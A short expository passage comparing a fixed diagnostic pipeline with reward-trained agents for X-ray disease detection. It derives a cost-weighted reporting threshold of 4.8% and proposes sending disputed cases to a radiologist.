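Harmful errors may strengthen the case for training, because avoiding each one matters more, but they also make it more important that someone can predict and inspect what the system does. If a missed disease does harm *M* and a false alarm does harm *F*, the policy with the lowest expected harm is to report the disease whenever its probability is above *F* / (*F* + *M*). When a miss is 20 times as harmful as a false alarm, that threshold is 4.8%. A fixed pipeline with calibrated scores can apply this threshold exactly, while a reward of 1 for each correct answer trains an agent to treat both errors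 as equally harmful.

A fixed pipeline can also send the disputed cases to a person. In the example of 100 X-ray questions, if a radiologist settled all 30 disputed cases correctly, the system would match a perfect chooser. If that is too much work, the same 30 cases, once labelled, are the ones to use for training.
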